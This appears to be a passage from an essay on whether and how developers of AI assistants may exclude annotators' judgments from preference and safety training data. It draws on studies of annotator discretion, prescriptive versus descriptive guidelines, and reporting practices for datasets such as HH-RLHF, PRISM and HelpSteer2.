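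The detailed guidelines worked, but the experiment did not measure whether the annotators who followed them agreed with them. Some may have labelled posts against their own convictions, as prescriptive guidelines require. The nurse could do the same, and her disagreement with the definition reaches the training data only because she acts on it.

Prescriptive guidelines fit extension well. Descriptive guidelines fit two of Coyne's accounts, since a developer can record people's views either as evidence or because those people have a right to decide. In both cases, excluding someone for holding an unpopular view would work against the developer's purpose. The developer could still exclude mistakes, but Röttger and colleagues admit that mistakes are hard to identify in descriptive data, where no label is officially correct.

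A developer might try to avoid the nurse's objection by asking her a factual question that she could answer without accepting that silence is harmless, such as whether a response states a dose. But in *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label the same things differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether those things break a rule. Models trained on the factual labels made notable errors when judging rule-breaking. The developer can still use the nurse's answer, but it must take responsibility for inferring "harmful" from "states a dose" and should not present that conclusion as her judgment.

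### How much discretion annotators have

Even detailed guidelines leave gaps and conflicts that annotators must resolve themselves. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares this discretion with that of judges, who have to decide cases where legal principles conflict or give no answer.

To measure it, they took comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They chose 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which response each principle favoured. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses, so annotators had to decide which mattered more. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or none favoured either response.

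When the principles did favour the same response, the recorded human choice went against them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because the researchers took the 21 principles from another project and did not show that these annotators had worked under them. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge of which response a principle favours. Its own choices went against its reading of the principles less than 1% of the time, so the measure partly reflects how far people differ from GPT-4o. The figures also do not estimate premise rejection, since carelessness, ordinary disagreement and missing principles would all raise them.

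The departures seem to carry over into training. Two reward models that the researchers fine-tuned on HH-RLHF went against agreed principles in 22–23% of cases, not far below the human rate.

The comparison with judges is useful because courts control discretion in ways that annotation does not. Judges generally explain their decisions, and other courts can correct them. Annotators normally don't explain their clicks, and a trained assistant can repeat the effect of a click across millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues conclude that annotators have unchecked power. A developer that removes annotators without explanation also has unchecked power, since nobody outside the company can review that decision.

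### Arguments for and against exclusion

The case for excluding these answers starts from Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that developers must establish whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. The social worker who chose the shorter note was asked which note was less harmful, but she gave no opinion on that, so no voting rule or weight can recover one.

Annotators also need to apply safety standards uniformly. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a social media company, which needs labels that follow its content policy to train moderation models. If some annotators use the developer's definition of harm and others use the nurse's, the assistant may answer one question about doses and refuse a similar one for no reason a user could discover. The earlier jailbreak experiment, which mixed two standards without marking them, shows that this risk is real.

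Outsiders can also read and dispute written guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues point out. When the nurse changes the standard through her clicks, nobody else can see the change or object to it. Even if she is right about paracetamol, the next annotator who ignores the definition may be wrong about something equally dangerous.

Critics of exclusion can cite Conitzer and colleagues, who ask whether developers could abuse "corrections" to human feedback "to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". They ask this while discussing behavioural effects, such as indecision about moral choices, and give no example of abuse. But the worry applies more strongly to premise rejection, because the developer decides whether to delete objections to its own task.

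The argument from measurement also depends on the developer having asked the right question. Annotators who follow the definition measure whether a response withholds doses. If what the developer actually cares about is whether people get hurt, the nurse's answer may be the better measurement.

Voting theory offers limited protection here. Conitzer and colleagues discuss anonymity, the requirement that an outcome stay the same if two voters swap ballots. On any single comparison, anonymity prevents a developer from ignoring the nurse because of who she is. But it allows the developer to delete every "neither" vote, and so remove one kind of objection completely, as long as the rule applies to every voter. Conitzer and colleagues also leave open whether democratic norms like this should apply to AI training at all.

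Supporters of exclusion can answer the charge of abuse by choosing their rule before they see any results, so that they can't pick the one that produces the reward model they want. But a developer could still target an objection it expects. For example, a developer that knows how nurses feel about the definition could decide in advance to remove anyone who prefers responses that state a dose.

A better answer is that the nurse's objection belongs in the guidelines and not in the labels. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive guidelines as "a call to action", because either annotators have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. If the developer changes the definition, every annotator will apply the improved version, and outsiders can read it. Critics can reply that this only works if somebody who can change the guidelines reads the objection. Röttger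 and colleagues also warn that guideline writers may disregard minority beliefs if they do not include marginalised people in the process.

This last exchange seems to settle the nurse's case. A developer can defend leaving her dose judgments out of data meant to teach a single definition, as long as her objection reaches someone who can change that definition before the assistant is released. Otherwise, the developer removes the people most likely to notice a dangerous rule and trains on those who follow it. Neither side's arguments justify removing her judgments of recipes.

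Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PRISM gives another reason to remove answers instead of annotators. The median annotator gave conflicting ratings on 56% of the similar pairs they had rated. Excluding anyone who did so at least that often would remove about half of these annotators.

### What a defensible exclusion would document

A developer that excludes data should be able to show that it set the exclusion rule before seeing the results. In the father's apology example, keeping or excluding the 20 objectors decides which draft wins, so a developer that has seen both results can pick the winner through its choice of rule. The rule should also specify whether it removes people, judgments or whole comparisons.

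*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives a fairly good account of an exclusion, although it concerns comparisons of story-writing systems, not reward model data. The researchers recruited 100 annotators and excluded 10% of them for not being native English speakers or for submitting the task more than once against instructions. They also described a filter they chose not to use, so readers can see who else might have been excluded. Each annotator estimated the probability of preferring one system to another, and the filter would have removed anyone whose probabilities for X over Y and for Y over X added up to more than 1.1.

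The developer should also record why an annotator departed from the instructions, because the right response depends on the reason. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases that majority voting treats alike: annotators who misunderstood need training, an ambiguous policy needs rewriting, and a real difference in values calls for deliberation about whose view to follow.

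Oesterling and colleagues are wary of asking people for their reasons, which is expensive and can produce explanations invented afterwards, so they fit a small model to each annotator's past labels instead. The model uses the presence of 483 concepts in a text, such as ammunition, and learns which ones lead that annotator to call it unsafe. It predicted the annotator's choice more than 80% of the time on labels from AI models.

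Such a model might show that the nurse does not treat doses as harmful, but it could not show whether she had misread the policy or rejected it. It also assumes that no concept can make a text safer, so it could learn that a warning makes a dose acceptable to her only if its list included a separate concept for doses without warnings.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows what a developer can miss without written reasons. In one comparison from HelpSteer2, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks for the concern in English. The other, which the annotators preferred, is longer and asks what the two words mean. In their notes, the annotators called the first response "a little snarky" and said its request for English seemed dismissive. Without those notes, an observer might conclude that they wanted more detail. Written reasons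 can mislead, as people's failure to notice switched answers showed, but they can also correct a plausible wrong guess. Using both methods would let the developer check each against the other.

The developer should keep a link between each judgment and the instruction behind it. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators in most projects never record which guideline they relied on. The paper proposes storing the guidelines with the label. If annotators could also mark a guideline as understood but rejected, the nurse's objection would be attached to the exact sentence she disputes.

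Reporting results both with and without the excluded group is just as important, as survey economists learned from their disputes over protesters. For a reward model, this requires a retraining experiment like the one described earlier. The developer could also use a measure from Buyl and colleagues, who calculate how often annotators side with one principle when it conflicts with another. If annotators sided with "give people information they need to stay safe" over "withhold dangerous details" 45% of the time before an exclusion and 30% afterwards, the exclusion would have changed the priorities in the data, regardless of its effect on agreement among annotators.

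Finally, the developer should keep the original judgments under anonymous identifiers, so that other researchers can try a different rule.

Published research often does not meet much simpler standards. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. They say every paper should report certain details, including any filtering after annotation. Reporting has improved, but papers often leave out how researchers trained annotators, what they paid them and how they resolved disagreements. The model matched the researchers' agreed labels (0.606, where 1 is perfect) about as well as people matched each other (0.585), but both scores show only moderate agreement.

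Of the preference datasets discussed so far, HelpSteer2-Preference probably comes closest to meeting these requirements. NVIDIA published its exclusion rules, reported agreement before and after applying them, and collected a written justification for each choice. Other researchers have since analysed the individual judgments. But higher agreement does not replace a comparison of reward models trained with and without the excluded judgments, and the justifications explain why annotators preferred a response, not why they objected to the task.

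PRISM and PluriHarms identify which ratings came from the same person, which let Ghafouri and colleagues compare harm verdicts with and without inconsistent annotators. Neither dataset records whether people accepted the task. HH-RLHF meets the fewest requirements because its public files contain only chosen and rejected responses, so outsiders cannot tell who made each choice or test a different exclusion rule. None of these projects appears to have publicly fixed its exclusion rule in advance or asked annotators whether they rejected the standard they had to apply.
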